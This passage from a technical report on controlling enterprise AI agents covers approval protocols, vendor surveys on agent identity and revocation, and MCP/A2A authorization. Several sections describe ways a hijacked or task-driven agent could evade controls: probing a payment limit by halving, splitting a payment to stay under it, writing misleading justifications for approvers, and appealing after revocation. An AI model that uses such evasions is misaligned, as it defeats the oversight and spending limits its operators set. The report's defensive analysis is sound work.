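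The retry counter could also stop legitimate work. It counts denials by action within a session, and another sample policy forbids further attempts after three denials. If three different invoices in Alice's batch were over her limit, the next payment would fail whatever its size, and the whole session would wait for a person. McGuinness's profile handles this better because each denial concerns one invoice.

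### Managers who approve everything

A standard way to request approval makes prompts easier to send, which adds to the risk of reflexive approval that South describes. If 5% of the invoices in a batch exceed the limit, Alice's manager gets ten requests in 67 minutes. A manager with 20 employees running such batches at once would get 200, or one every 20 seconds.

McGuinness concedes that the volume of approval requests can overwhelm reviewers and make a deployment unusable. He suggests approving low-risk requests automatically, reviewing requests in batches, granting permissions in advance, or having one approval cover a whole class of actions. In his agent example, a request to use one customer-search tool leads to seven days' access to every tool of that kind. That approval is safer than a forgotten exception on a list, because it expires and the decision point rechecks it each time it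 is used. But the reviewer still hasn't seen most of the actions it permits.

Batching is the better remedy for Alice's run. The company could have the decision point evaluate all 200 invoices before the first payment and send the ten that need approval as one request. The manager would see them together and could approve nine and reject one. This works because the invoices exist in advance. An agent that discovers its work as it goes would still interrupt people or need a broader approval.

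McGuinness also allows an AI model to act as the reviewer, under the same rules against self-approval that apply to a person. A model doesn't get tired, but a forged invoice that misled the checking agent could also mislead the reviewing model.

### Refusals that help an attacker

A detailed refusal can show a hijacked agent how the policy works. Sato's list of permitted actions is the clearest case, because it shows an attacker which actions are available. Sato requires the reason to be specific enough to guide the agent without revealing anything that would help it get around the policy, and a single sentence often can't do both. McGuinness would keep the reasons shown to users separate from the diagnostics for administrators, and advises against revealing internal policy identifiers or approvers' names to callers who don't need them.

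Withholding the reason for a refusal does little to hide a dollar limit. An attacker who knows only that $14,500 is too much can find the limit to the nearest dollar in at most 14 attempts by halving the range each time, even if every reply is just yes or no. The company can hide the limit only by restricting attempts or by noticing the pattern of requests. Withholding the name of the manager who approves exceptions gives more protection, because the attacker can't work it out from yes-or-no replies and could use it to send her a convincing email.

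Requestable denials add a risk because they contain web addresses. A compromised decision point could send the gateway to an attacker's form that collects credentials or business information. McGuinness therefore requires an automated gateway to check that each address belongs to a trusted host before using it.

### Two payments of $7,250

The agent could also split invoice 120 into two payments of $7,250. Each is under the limit, so the decision point permits both without starting an approval process. A better refusal gives a well-behaved agent a legitimate alternative, but it doesn't stop an agent from splitting the payment if the agent puts finishing the batch first or an attacker controls it.

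The company has to prevent this in its policy. The simplest rule is to require each payment to equal the full amount of its invoice. The decision point can check this without any record of past payments. If the company allows partial payments, the decision point needs a running total for each invoice. The decision point should also refuse other payments on an invoice while an approval request is pending. If the manager has rejected the invoice, the decision point should stop offering approval for it, or the agent could keep asking until somebody agreed.

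### Approving one payment and making another

The manager may approve a description that doesn't match what the agent does. In step 2, the agent supplies the business justification, so a hijacked agent can write a persuasive one. McGuinness leaves the approver's screen out of scope. A product could therefore show the manager "annual maintenance, due today" in large type and the recipient's account in small type, or omit the account.

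The profile better protects against changes to a request after approval. By default, an approval covers only the subject, resource and action in the original denial, plus any parts of the context the decision point has marked as relevant. In Alice's example, the amount is part of the resource, so an approval for $14,500 doesn't cover $41,500. If the company had put the amount in the context and the decision point hadn't marked it, the approval would cover invoice 120 at any amount. The same risk applies to the recipient's account.

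Sato's draft has a check with a similar aim, but it compares only the name of the action the agent declared with the name of the action it carried out. An agent that declared `ProcessPayment` and paid the wrong account would pass the check.

Yossif's proposal goes further by having the person's own device produce a cryptographic proof tied to the amount and the recipient, much like the signed evidence Chen and colleagues want. If the manager's device displayed the same details that it signed, the proof would show which payment she approved, but not that the supplier's invoice was genuine.

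### What exists so far

The Authorization API has been adopted much more widely than the profiles built on it. The OpenID Foundation's *AuthZEN Work Group Announces Authorization Interop Results* lists nine companies whose products passed a joint test using a to-do-list application, and IDPro's *Updates from AuthZEN* counts 12 conformant implementations. The Dutch government has its own version of the specification, Logius' *NLgov Profile for OpenID AuthZEN Authorization API 1.0.0*.

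None of this covers requestable denials. When the OpenID Foundation announced the two profiles in June 2026, interoperability testing was still to come. The announcement includes endorsements from Okta, SailPoint and other vendors, which show interest but don't show that any of them has a working product. McGuinness writes that the edges "still need to be battle-tested" and asks developers to report where the handoff fails. A company could build the five steps today, but it should expect to change them, and it can't assume that another vendor's approval service will work with its gateway.

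### A refusal that means "stop"

If Alice cancels the run at 09:12, the reply to the agent's next payment request should ideally include an instruction to stop, and not to retry or look for a workaround. Sato's draft comes closest to this with two codes. `MANDATE_REVOKED` means that someone has withdrawn the agent's authorization, and `MISSION_INVALID` means that the task has been suspended or abandoned, or has failed.

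The instructions around those codes are less helpful. Sato's refusals include a field showing whether the agent can ask for a human decision. As written, the field is false only if a request is already pending or the system doesn't support such requests. An agent with revoked authority could therefore receive a refusal showing that it can appeal, and the enforcement component would have to accept the appeal. `MISSION_INVALID` also blocks every action, including the clean-up after Alice's 36 payments, until someone resolves the task's status.

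McGuinness's profile has no code for a cancelled task. The closest code, `approval_expired`, covers both revoked and expired approvals, and in both cases the suggested next step is to request another approval. If Alice's manager withdrew her approval of invoice 120 because she suspected fraud, the gateway would follow that suggestion and ask her to approve it again.

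## What surveys say about how enterprises control their agents

To stop a payments agent partway through a run, a company has to know that the agent exists, which credentials it uses and who may revoke them. Most public evidence on whether companies know these things comes from surveys. More than a dozen appeared in 2026, and companies that sell software for controlling agents paid for most of them.

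The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, reports the most detailed results on identity in *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026). Aembit, an identity vendor, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. Strata, another identity vendor, had commissioned an earlier survey from the Alliance. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) covers chief information security officers (CISOs) and other senior security executives in six countries. VentureBeat, a technology news outlet, ran its own survey for *The agent security gap*. ISACA (2026), a professional association, surveyed people who work in audit, governance, security and privacy.

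| Survey | What the sponsor sells | Respondents | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strata, run by the Alliance | Identity software | 285 IT and security professionals | September and October 2025 |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Aembit | Access management for agents and other software | 228 IT and security professionals | January 2026 |
| ISACA | Training and professional credentials | More than 3,400 professionals | Results released in March and May 2026 |
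| VentureBeat | News and research | 107 companies with more than 100 employees | June 2026 |
| Okta | Identity software | 306 senior security executives | Completed June 2026 |

The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, also asked about agents in its 2026 identity survey, according to ITPro's *Agent identity governance can't keeping up with adoption rates*.

### An identity for each agent

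In the survey for Aembit, 68% of organizations couldn't clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* gives the full results on how organizations represent an agent when it performs an action:

- 52% use an application or workload identity
- 43% use a shared or generic service account
- 36% give the agent its own dedicated identity
- 31% let it operate under a human user's identity
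- 12% are unsure

These percentages add up to 174% because one organization can use several methods. The 36% therefore includes any organization that gives dedicated identities to some of its agents, even if the rest share an account.

The 52% is harder to interpret. Kasselman and colleagues want every agent to have its own workload identity, so this answer might come from a company that followed their draft exactly, or from one that runs 20 agents under one workload identity and can't tell them apart. The Cloud Security Alliance summarizes the results under the heading "Most AI agents borrow identities", but the answers don't establish that.

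VentureBeat's question was closer to what Alice's company would want to know. About 32% of companies said every agent has its own scoped, managed identity. Another 48% said some agents do but many share credentials, and 32% said agents mostly run on shared API keys or on credentials borrowed from people and service accounts. These answers overlap too, although a company where every agent has its own identity shouldn't have agents sharing credentials. Of the 107 companies, 34 said every agent has its own identity, but VentureBeat counts only 22 in that group when it compares companies with and without sharing. About a dozen companies probably gave contradictory answers. Counting only those 22, the share falls from 32% to 21%.

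### Where the 21.9% and 45.6% come from

Articles about agent security also often report that only 21.9% of teams treat agents as independent identities and that 45.6% rely on shared API keys. Both figures appear in Intelligibberish's *88% of Organizations Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Claw Times credits the 45.6% figure to Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents and APIs, but The Nexus Guard, in *45.6% of AI Agents Share Credentials. Only 21.9% Have Their Own Identity*, credits both figures to AGAT Software.

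The two percentages most likely come from Gravitee's report *State of AI Agent Security 2026*, but accounts of its sample conflict. In its press release, Gravitee (2026) describes 750 chief technology officers and technology vice presidents, and includes neither percentage. According to Gravitee's *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms*, the polling company Opinion Matters surveyed those 750 people in December 2025, 500 in the US and 250 in the UK, all at banks and other firms with at least 250 employees. But OODA Loop's *Most enterprises can't stop stage-three AI agent threats, VentureBeat survey finds* gives Gravitee's sample as 919 executives and practitioners. A second group of respondents could explain the difference, but the press release doesn't mention one.

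The figures have also changed meaning as people repeated them. The Nexus Guard's headline reports a share of technical teams as a share of agents. The 45.6% covers only how agents authenticate to each other. Alice's company could be counted in that figure because the payments agent and the checking agent share a key, even if each had its own identity at the bank.

Even careful summaries of the surveys can contain errors. Kiteworks' *AI Agent Governance Gap Confirmed by Three 2026 Surveys* (2026) reports that 54% of Okta's respondents worry about deepfakes getting past authentication, but the figure in Okta's own report is 45%.

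### Why estimates of the same thing differ

The published estimates of how many organizations give agents their own identity run from about 21% to 36%, but they count different things:

| Estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 21% (VentureBeat, 22 of 107) | Companies in the group where every agent has its own identity |
| 21.9% (probably Gravitee) | Teams that treat agents as independent, identity-bearing entities |
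| 32% (VentureBeat) | Companies that said every agent has its own identity, including some that also reported sharing |
| 36% (Help Net Security, on the survey for Aembit) | Organizations that use dedicated identities, possibly alongside other methods |

None of these figures is a share of agents. Suppose, for example, that nine small companies each have 10 agents with their own identities, and one large company has 910 agents on a shared account. Ninety percent of the companies give every agent an identity, but only 9% of the agents have one.

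The surveys also questioned different kinds of people. A security chief may describe the company's policy, while an engineer may describe what she does in practice, such as pasting a key into a settings file. VentureBeat's sample is mostly companies with 101 to 1,000 employees, and Okta's is a third British and a quarter Japanese.

Some of the variation could also be chance. If VentureBeat's 107 companies were a random sample, the 95% margin of error on the 32% would be:

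1.96 × √(0.32 × 0.68 ÷ 107) ≈ 0.088, or about ±9 percentage points

The true share could then be anywhere from 23% to 41%, a range wide enough to explain the difference between 32% and 36%. But the formula doesn't account for the fact that companies chose to take part. If companies that had recently had a scare were more eager to answer, a larger sample would have the same bias.

Breakdowns within a survey are even less reliable. Okta reports that German security chiefs are the most confident in their oversight of agents, but that 58% of them rate their governance in the bottom two of four levels. German respondents made up 8.5% of the sample, or about 26 people.

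The same problem affects VentureBeat's comparison of incident rates. Among companies with credential sharing, 47 of 74 (63.5%) had an incident or near miss in the past year, compared with 9 of 22 (40.9%) where every agent had its own identity. VentureBeat says the 23-point difference "suggests significance" but cautions that it doesn't prove causation. By the usual calculation, the margin of error on that difference is also about 23 points, so the data are barely compatible with no difference. Larger companies could also have more sharing and more incidents because they run more agents.

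### Permission to do only the job

More companies believe that their agents have appropriate access than have restricted that access. Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research firm, and the vendor Cequence Security surveyed 202 IT and security leaders. TechFinitive's *Enterprises left exposed by AI agent access, study finds* reports that 94% were confident that their agents didn't have too much access, but only 33% limited agents to the access they needed. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* splits the 94% into 48.5% who were very confident and 45.5% who were only somewhat confident, so the contrast is smaller than it looks.

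Respondents to the survey for Aembit gave answers that are in similar tension. 57% had moderate or high confidence that agents' access was appropriately scoped, and 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than necessary, so at least 31% must have given both answers. They may have been thinking of their own company for one question and of agents in general for the other.

Fewer companies report having a control when surveys define it more strictly. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), a survey for the identity vendor Token Security, found that 68% of companies review agents' permissions and 66% have clear guardrails that define what agents may do. VentureBeat found that 49% enforce scoped permissions while agents run. Kiteworks, which sells software for controlling access to sensitive data, surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals at organizations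 with at least 1,000 employees and found that 26% restrict agents to an authorized task and set of data. Alice's company could count toward the 66% by writing her $10,000 limit into a policy document, but it would count toward the 49% only if something checked each payment against the limit.

Okta's often quoted 46% is the share of executives who agreed that they can centrally control what agents have access to, so it measures confidence rather than enforcement. Another 45% figure is the share who said they can authorize an agent's individual tool calls using context and clues about intent. Fewer than 30% strongly agreed with either statement.

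Agents often exceed these permissions. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) describes a survey of 445 IT and security professionals for the vendor Zenity. In it, 53% said agents had exceeded their intended permissions. The true share may be higher, because companies that can't detect violations could miss them and answer no.

### Credentials that outlive the job

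In the Strata survey, 44% of organizations said their agents log in with static API keys, 43% with usernames and passwords, and 35% with shared service accounts. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

Akeyless' *New Research Shows AI Agents Are Outpacing Identity Security* (2026) covers 400 IT and security leaders. All of their organizations (100%) used some kind of persistent credential for agents, and only 45% used any short-lived ones. Akeyless, which sells short-lived credentials, defines "persistent" broadly enough to include OAuth tokens. The payments agent's token might last only five minutes and still count as persistent, so the 100% partly reflects the definition. The 45% is more informative, because a company that uses no short-lived credentials can't rely on expiry to stop an agent.

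Replacing long-lived credentials regularly makes them safer. In the survey for Aembit, a third of respondents didn't know how often agents' credentials were replaced. SANS found that 59% of organizations replace fewer than half of their machine credentials each quarter. Its respondents feared breaking a service that still depended on the old credential. But the SANS figures cover all machine credentials, including those of ordinary scripts, so they don't show whether agents' credentials are replaced less often than others.

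Only 21% of Okta's respondents said they govern agents through shared credentials or service accounts with broad permissions, while 69% of VentureBeat's companies had credential sharing somewhere among their agents. Okta lists the 21% alongside other approaches, such as treating agents exactly like people or leaving them to the team that deployed them. A company could therefore report one of those other approaches to Okta and still have two agents sharing a key.

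Kiteworks reports that the password-manager company 1Password surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US companies in May and June 2026. Forty percent of the developers said they give agents access that stays active after the task is finished.

### A list of agents, and someone responsible for each

A company can't revoke the access of an agent it has no record of. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) reports that 21% of organizations in the Strata survey had a real-time inventory of their agents, 32% had records that weren't real-time, 32% planned to build an inventory within a year and 8% had none. Okta asked a less demanding question, and 47% of executives were confident that they could identify all their agents.

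In the survey for Token Security, 68% of respondents had high confidence in their visibility, but 82% had discovered agents they didn't know about in the past year. These answers don't strictly contradict each other, because finding an unknown agent shows that discovery works as well as that it was needed. But they do show that a company can feel well informed while its list of agents is incomplete.

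Abandoned projects are one source of forgotten agents. The EMA survey found that companies had paused, discontinued or abandoned 30% of their agent pilots. SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* adds that many of these pilots had access to live systems and that nobody had fully cleaned up afterwards.

Responsibility for agents is spread across departments. In the survey for Aembit, 28% said the security team is mainly responsible for agents' identity and access, 21% said development or engineering, 19% said IT and 9% said the identity team. In the Strata survey, 39% named security and 32% named IT. Sharing the work isn't necessarily a problem, provided somebody has the right to cancel a particular agent's access. In the Zenity survey, which comes closest to measuring this, only 15% of respondents said that more than three-quarters of their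 company's agents have an owner.

Knowing who owns an agent also matters after a payment goes wrong. According to Strata, 28% of organizations could reliably trace an agent's actions to a human sponsor in all their environments.

### Human approval

Survey figures are more encouraging for human approval than for other controls, though they depend heavily on which actions a question covers. Strata reports that 62% of organizations require a person to approve financial transactions, 68% system changes and 69% access to sensitive data. In the survey for Token Security, 53% of respondents let agents handle low-risk tasks alone but review riskier ones, while 13% let agents work fully autonomously.

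The figures are lower in surveys that asked broader questions. In ISACA's poll, which asked about AI systems in general, 36% said people approve most AI-generated actions beforehand, 26% said people review selected decisions afterwards and 20% didn't know. A company that reviews only payments above $10,000 would fall outside the 36%, although that may be the better arrangement for Alice's run. Kiteworks found that 30% require a person's review before an AI system gets access to high-risk data. In the SANS survey, nearly four in ten used human approval for agents' actions, and no safeguard was more common.

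The survey results count companies that have a human in the approval process. They don't measure how many requests that human read or refused, so some of these companies may have managers who approve everything.

### Stopping an agent that is already running

Several surveys include questions about stopping agents or AI systems, but only Okta's reports a time for revoking an agent's access.

| Survey | What it covers | Result |
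|---|---|---|
| Okta | Time to revoke an agent's access after a breach | 26% within minutes; 55% within hours; 5% can't identify or stop a rogue agent |
| ISACA | Time to halt an AI system after a security incident | 32% within 60 minutes; 7% longer; 56% don't know |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Aembit | Methods for containing an agent | 49% disable its identity or revoke tokens; 42% shut down its computing environment; 33% change access policies in real time |
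| Kiteworks | A single control to end an agent's access to all systems | 21% have one |
| Akeyless | Estimated time to deal with a compromised agent | 14 hours on average to detect it, then nearly a week to contain and remediate |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Token Security | Retiring agents | 21% have a formal process; 19% are highly confident that they retire agents fully |

Okta doesn't make clear whether the 55% includes the 26%. If it does, 40% of companies need longer than hours or gave some other answer. If it doesn't, 81% can act within hours, and 14% need longer or gave some other answer. Okta also compares companies by how they rate their own governance, and reports that half of those in the "advanced" group revoke access within minutes. Okta defines "advanced" as having automated, real-time access controls, so it is surprising that the other half can't.

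Even the better survey answers may be too slow for Alice's company. When the manager learns of the problem at 09:12, the agent has 164 payments left and will finish in about 55 minutes. A company that needs ten minutes to revoke access would let another 30 payments through, and one that needs an hour wouldn't stop any. If detection took 14 hours, the speed of revocation would make no difference to the run.

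ISACA's 56% measures what respondents knew, which may differ from what their companies can do. An auditor may not know how long a shutdown takes even if the engineers do. The European results are similar. SecurityBrief UK's *European firms lack AI shutdown plans, survey finds* (2026) reports that 59% of 681 professionals didn't know how quickly they could halt a system, and 21% thought they could do it within half an hour. ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) reports that 39% didn't know whether their organization had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems. ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* reports that only 12% had a documented process that they tested regularly. The 12% is probably the most useful of these figures, because a company can only find out how long it takes to stop an agent by testing.

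A company may need both of the most common methods in the survey for Aembit, but the percentages don't show how many companies use both or whether helper agents also stop. All the times are respondents' estimates, so no survey has yet measured an exposure window.

### What the sponsors have to gain

Companies that sell security tools benefit when their surveys find problems, and some of those problems depend on how the company interprets the answers. For Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), the research firm Apprize360 surveyed 292 executives and 492 knowledge workers in March 2026. Only 34% of the executives said they always treat agents and other automated systems with "the same level of rigor and vigilance" as people, and Okta describes the rest as applying weaker controls. In the June survey of security chiefs, one in four said they treat agents exactly like people. Okta presents that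 as a problem too, because identity systems built for people don't suit agents. A company can reasonably apply equal rigor with different tools, but Okta's interpretations make either answer a reason to buy such tools.

Other sponsors stretch their results in similar ways:

- Kaplan, Aembit's director of content marketing, writes that agents are "rarely assigned a distinct identity" in *Introducing the Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*. The survey he is introducing has 36% of organizations assigning one.
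- Strata says nearly 80% of organizations that deploy autonomous AI can't tell in real time what it is doing or who is responsible. The underlying result is that 21% have a real-time inventory, and a list of agents isn't a record of their actions.
- Zenity's chief executive says agents routinely exceed their permissions at nine in ten organizations. That counts everyone who didn't answer "never", but only 53% reported that it had happened.

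Okta's *Survey* (2026) tested demand for Cross App Access, a protocol that Okta promotes, among 150 IT and security decision-makers. Of these, 95% thought a standard of this kind would improve their confidence in deploying AI. This is weak evidence for that particular protocol, because few security managers would say that a security standard made them less confident.

Reported confidence depends on which answers a survey's sponsor chooses to count, even if the sponsor has no interest in the result. In the Strata survey, only 18% of respondents were "highly confident" that their identity systems could manage agents, while in Okta's March survey, 96% of executives were confident that theirs could secure non-human identities. Another 35% of Strata's respondents were moderately confident and 29% were slightly confident. Including them brings Strata's total to 82%, which is closer to Okta's figure.

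Surveys by organizations that aren't identity vendors support the same general finding. In VentureBeat's stricter count, about a fifth of companies have full per-agent identity. Most of ISACA's respondents couldn't say how quickly they could halt an AI system, and Deloitte found that about 80% of organizations lack mature governance for agents. However, Deloitte sells advice on AI governance, and ISACA sells training in it.

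Respondents, by contrast, have a reason to understate the problem, since few executives want to describe their company as careless. In Okta's March survey, 90% of executives were confident that they could see which AI tools people use, while 52% of knowledge workers had used one without approval. The workers weren't necessarily at the same companies, but the difference suggests that executives overstate how much control they have. The gap in control could therefore be larger than the surveys show in some areas, even if sponsors exaggerate it in others.

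### Whether controls are improving

ISACA has the best year-on-year comparison, but it covers written policy rather than control of agents. The share of organizations with a formal, comprehensive AI policy rose from 28% in 2025 to 38% in 2026. Okta's larger increase, from 10% to 53%, compares answers to different questions. The first figure is the share with a well-developed strategy for non-human identities, and the second is the share with an established strategy for AI deployment. A company can have a plan for deploying AI without any plan for its agents' credentials.

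VentureBeat's repeated surveys show how unstable small samples can be. *Four of five enterprises that secured AI agent identities* reports that 65% of companies in a later wave enforced agents' permissions, up from 49% in June, while the share isolating high-risk agents fell from 30% to 18%. Companies may well have added permission checks over the summer, but so many are unlikely to have stopped isolating high-risk agents. Differences in who answered the survey better explain at least part of both changes.

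The wording of a survey question matters as much. In April and May, 26% of VentureBeat's respondents used OpenAI's security controls. In June, after VentureBeat reworded the question, 51% did.

Kiteworks' surveys don't show whether human oversight has declined, because both the question and the sample changed. In an earlier survey, described in Kiteworks' *2026 Data Security Forecast*, 59% of organizations had a human in the loop. In the second quarter of 2026, Kiteworks asked specifically about human review before an AI system gets access to high-risk data, and the figure was 30%. The sample went from 225 security, IT and risk leaders to 459 professionals at larger organizations.

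Even the Alliance's own surveys aren't comparable over time. In its survey for Strata, 40% of organizations had agents in production in autumn 2025, and in its survey for Aembit, 85% did in January 2026. Adoption is unlikely to have doubled in about three months, so the two surveys probably reached different kinds of organizations or counted different things as agents.

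## What agent software and recorded incidents show

Specifications, scans of live servers and incident reports each cover only part of the subject, but unlike survey answers, they don't depend on what respondents know and are willing to admit.

### What the Model Context Protocol requires

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server is a program that offers tools to agents. Suppose the procurement vendor runs one and Alice's checking agent uses it to read purchase orders. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the revision of 28 July, authorization is optional. If the vendor supports it and agents reach the server over the web, the exchange should go like this:

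1. The agent calls the server without a token. The server refuses with code 401 and points the agent to its authorization server.
2. The agent requests a token for this particular server. It sends a fingerprint of a one-time secret with the request and reveals the secret only when it collects the token, so an intercepted authorization code is useless on its own.
3. The agent sends the token with every request, and the server must check that the token is meant for it.
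4. If the server calls another service, it must get a separate token for that service and never forward the agent's.

An MCP server can also run on the user's computer, where the agent's program starts it directly. Such a server should skip this procedure and take its credentials from the computer's environment. The authorization rules don't limit how long those credentials last, so a developer can use a permanent API key that several agents share.

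The Model Context Protocol began with no authentication requirements. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the revisions up to November 2025, and the protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the later ones.

| Revision | Main changes to authorization |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No authentication requirements for remote servers |
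| March 2025 | OAuth 2.1 becomes the framework for web connections; clients can register themselves automatically |
| June 2025 | Servers publish the address of their authorization server and check that each token is meant for them |
| November 2025 | Clients can request extra scopes during a job; a web address can serve as a client's identifier |
| July 2026 | Clients check which authorization server sent a reply and keep separate credentials for each one; automatic registration is deprecated |

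Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six refinements in the latest revision and says none is a fundamentally new authorization concept.

Authorization is optional in both the June 2025 text of the Model Context Protocol (2025) and the November text, *Authorization* (2025), although Zhou and colleagues describe OAuth as mandatory from March 2025. The detailed OAuth rules apply only to those who support authorization, so a server that lets anyone in can still conform to the protocol.

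### Revocation and missing permissions in MCP

The July 2026 authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) include no procedure for revoking a token. MCP's list of the specifications it builds on omits both OAuth's revocation standard and its introspection standard. MCP's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived access tokens and requires authorization servers to replace the refresh token at each use if the client can't store a secret securely, as with an application on a laptop.

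A vendor can add revocation by checking each token with the issuer, but a vendor that only verifies signatures locally would also conform to MCP. Alice's company therefore can't tell how fast it could stop an agent just from knowing that a product supports MCP.

The rules for missing permissions are more developed. If the agent's token lacks a scope, the server should return OAuth's `insufficient_scope` error and list the scopes the operation needs. The agent should then request a token with those scopes plus any it requested before. It may retry a few times before treating the refusal as permanent.

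Keeping the old scopes avoids repeated prompts, but it also tends to expand an agent's access during a job. If the checking agent needs write access once, to attach a note to invoice 12's purchase order, it will probably still have that access at invoice 200. WorkOS, which sells login software, also points out that the specification doesn't include OAuth's standard for requiring a fresh login.

Client software doesn't always follow even the part that MCP defines. In February 2026, a user of the Cursor code editor reported in *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* that the editor offered no way to approve an extra scope, so the user had to log out completely and start again. A developer's post on OpenAI's forum, *Mixed Auth & Scope Escalation Dissonance with MCP Spec*, describes a discrepancy between the MCP rule and OpenAI's guidance for app developers. These are individual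 reports, and the companies may have fixed the problems since.

### What Agent2Agent leaves open

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) covers requests from one agent to another, such as the payments agent asking the checker to compare an invoice with its purchase order. Its May 2025 text did not cover how to get credentials. Version 1.0 followed in March 2026. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), a post from a project that builds identity software for agents, describes what the newer version does and doesn't define.

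An A2A agent must check authorization for every operation on a task, but each agent's developer sets the rules. An agent that lacks permission can pause the task and mark it `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED`. For example, if the checker can't open a purchase order, it pauses its task. The payments agent can then pause its own task, and the request eventually reaches Alice.

The A2A protocol's working draft explicitly leaves the scope, validity and revocation of the permission created by her approval to the agent's developer, the credential issuer or an extension. It does forbid an agent from assuming that a credential it got this way covers later messages in the same task.

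A2A requests are also harder for a gateway to check than MCP calls. An MCP call contains the name of the tool, and a mapping such as COAZ can add the amount of a payment. An A2A message has no field for the operation, so the receiving agent has to infer it from ordinary text. AGNTCY suggests an extension in which the caller declares the operation, but the declaration can only narrow the caller's existing permissions.

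### What scans of public servers found

Three studies measured how live MCP servers handle authentication, including *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) and *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026).

| | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla | Sohail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the servers came from | Two search engines for internet-connected devices | Eleven sources, including code sites, registries and scan databases | Two public registries |
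| Servers examined | 7,973 | 414 tested, of 640 confirmed | 76 reachable, of 179 listed |
| OAuth | 30% | 8% | Not counted separately |
| Static token or API key | 29% | Not counted separately | Not counted separately |
| No authentication | 41% | Not counted separately; 92% lacked OAuth | 9%; another 8% failed to connect |

The 92% and 41% figures are closer than they look, because a server without OAuth may still require an API key. In Zhou and colleagues' data, 70% of servers lacked OAuth. Some of the remaining difference is probably because Padilla's tests involved calling the servers' tools, which is easier when a server is open.

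Sohail's low figure depends heavily on one company. Of the 179 addresses, 150 came from the registry of Smithery, a hosting platform that puts a login in front of the servers it hosts. Among the servers that responded, 53 of Smithery's 56 required authentication, compared with 10 of the other 20. The most likely explanation is Smithery's default setting, since the platform runs the login itself, though Sohail cautions that security-conscious developers may prefer Smithery. Sohail dates the measurements to June 2025, about a year before Padilla's.

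An open server isn't necessarily a serious risk. Most of those in a random sample by Zhou and colleagues were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one exposed more than 5,000 internal customer records to anyone who connected, because a company had put an internal server online without a login. Padilla counted 687 tools that could run commands on the server's computer without access controls.

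OAuth doesn't guarantee safety either. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. The most common type, found in 97% of the servers, involved automatic registration. On some servers, an attacker could register a client with a return address the attacker controlled, then trick Alice into approving the client. The server would then send the authorization code to the attacker.

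However, the 119 were only 5% of the OAuth servers in the study. All 119 allowed automatic registration, and the selection excluded 316 servers because strict company access controls prevented testing. The servers left out were probably better protected than average, so the result doesn't show that every OAuth server is flawed.

The set of public servers also changes quickly. Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed in one run, 42% had disappeared three days later. Padilla takes this as a sign that developers deploy servers without a security review, although temporary outages would produce the same result. Either way, a company that lists the public servers its agents use might have to update the list within days.

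### What a scan can't see

None of these studies covers the servers that matter most to Alice's company. A scan from the internet can't reach servers inside a company's network or on an employee's laptop, and Sohail excluded private and invitation-only registries. Private servers could be safer, because the company controls who can connect, or less safe, because developers rely on the network instead of a login. The exposed customer records show that at least one company relied on its network this way, but we can't tell from one case how common this is.

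Scans also count servers rather than use. A forgotten demonstration has the same weight as a service that thousands of agents call every hour.

A scanner without credentials can't get past the login. It can detect that a server requires a token, but usually not how long tokens last, whether several agents share one, or how soon the server would reject a revoked one. The share of servers with OAuth therefore doesn't measure how many companies can stop an agent.

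### What vendors ship

The main product development of 2026 is an MCP extension that lets a company control, through its identity provider, which MCP servers its employees can use. It builds on the Identity Assertion grant. *MCP Enterprise-Managed Authorization, Explained (2026)* (MCP Directory, 2026) dates the extension's stable release to 18 June. InfoQ (2026) reports that the extension is meant to replace the separate consent prompt for each server.

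According to the announcement on the Model Context Protocol blog, Okta was the first identity provider to support it. Anthropic's Claude products and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code support it as clients, and the first servers to support it came from Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase. WorkOS also lists Datadog, Notion and Slack.

Under the Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, the identity provider can refuse new grants as soon as an employee's access is revoked, but tokens already issued can keep working until they expire unless someone also notifies the vendor. The MCP server's own authorization server issues those tokens and, as Atlassian says, stays in control of them. The procedure therefore doesn't support the claim, made on the same page, that revoking access at the identity provider takes effect "immediately across all MCP clients".

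The access rules follow the employee's groups and roles. That helps when Alice leaves the company, but it doesn't distinguish her payments agent from another agent she runs in the same application.

AGNTCY's identity service gives each agent its own identity by creating a separate OAuth client for it in the company's existing identity system, such as Okta or Microsoft Entra ID. An administrator can then allow or deny the agent's use of each tool, or require approval, in which case the service sends a notification to someone's device and waits for a response. The service checks these rules at every call, so a new "deny" rule can block the agent's next call, such as a payment.

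The rules depend on the tool's name, which is too coarse for Alice's limit. Every payment uses `create_payment`, so her manager would have to approve either all 200 or none. AGNTCY has also published an example of a token tied to a single task, but its service doesn't issue such tokens yet.

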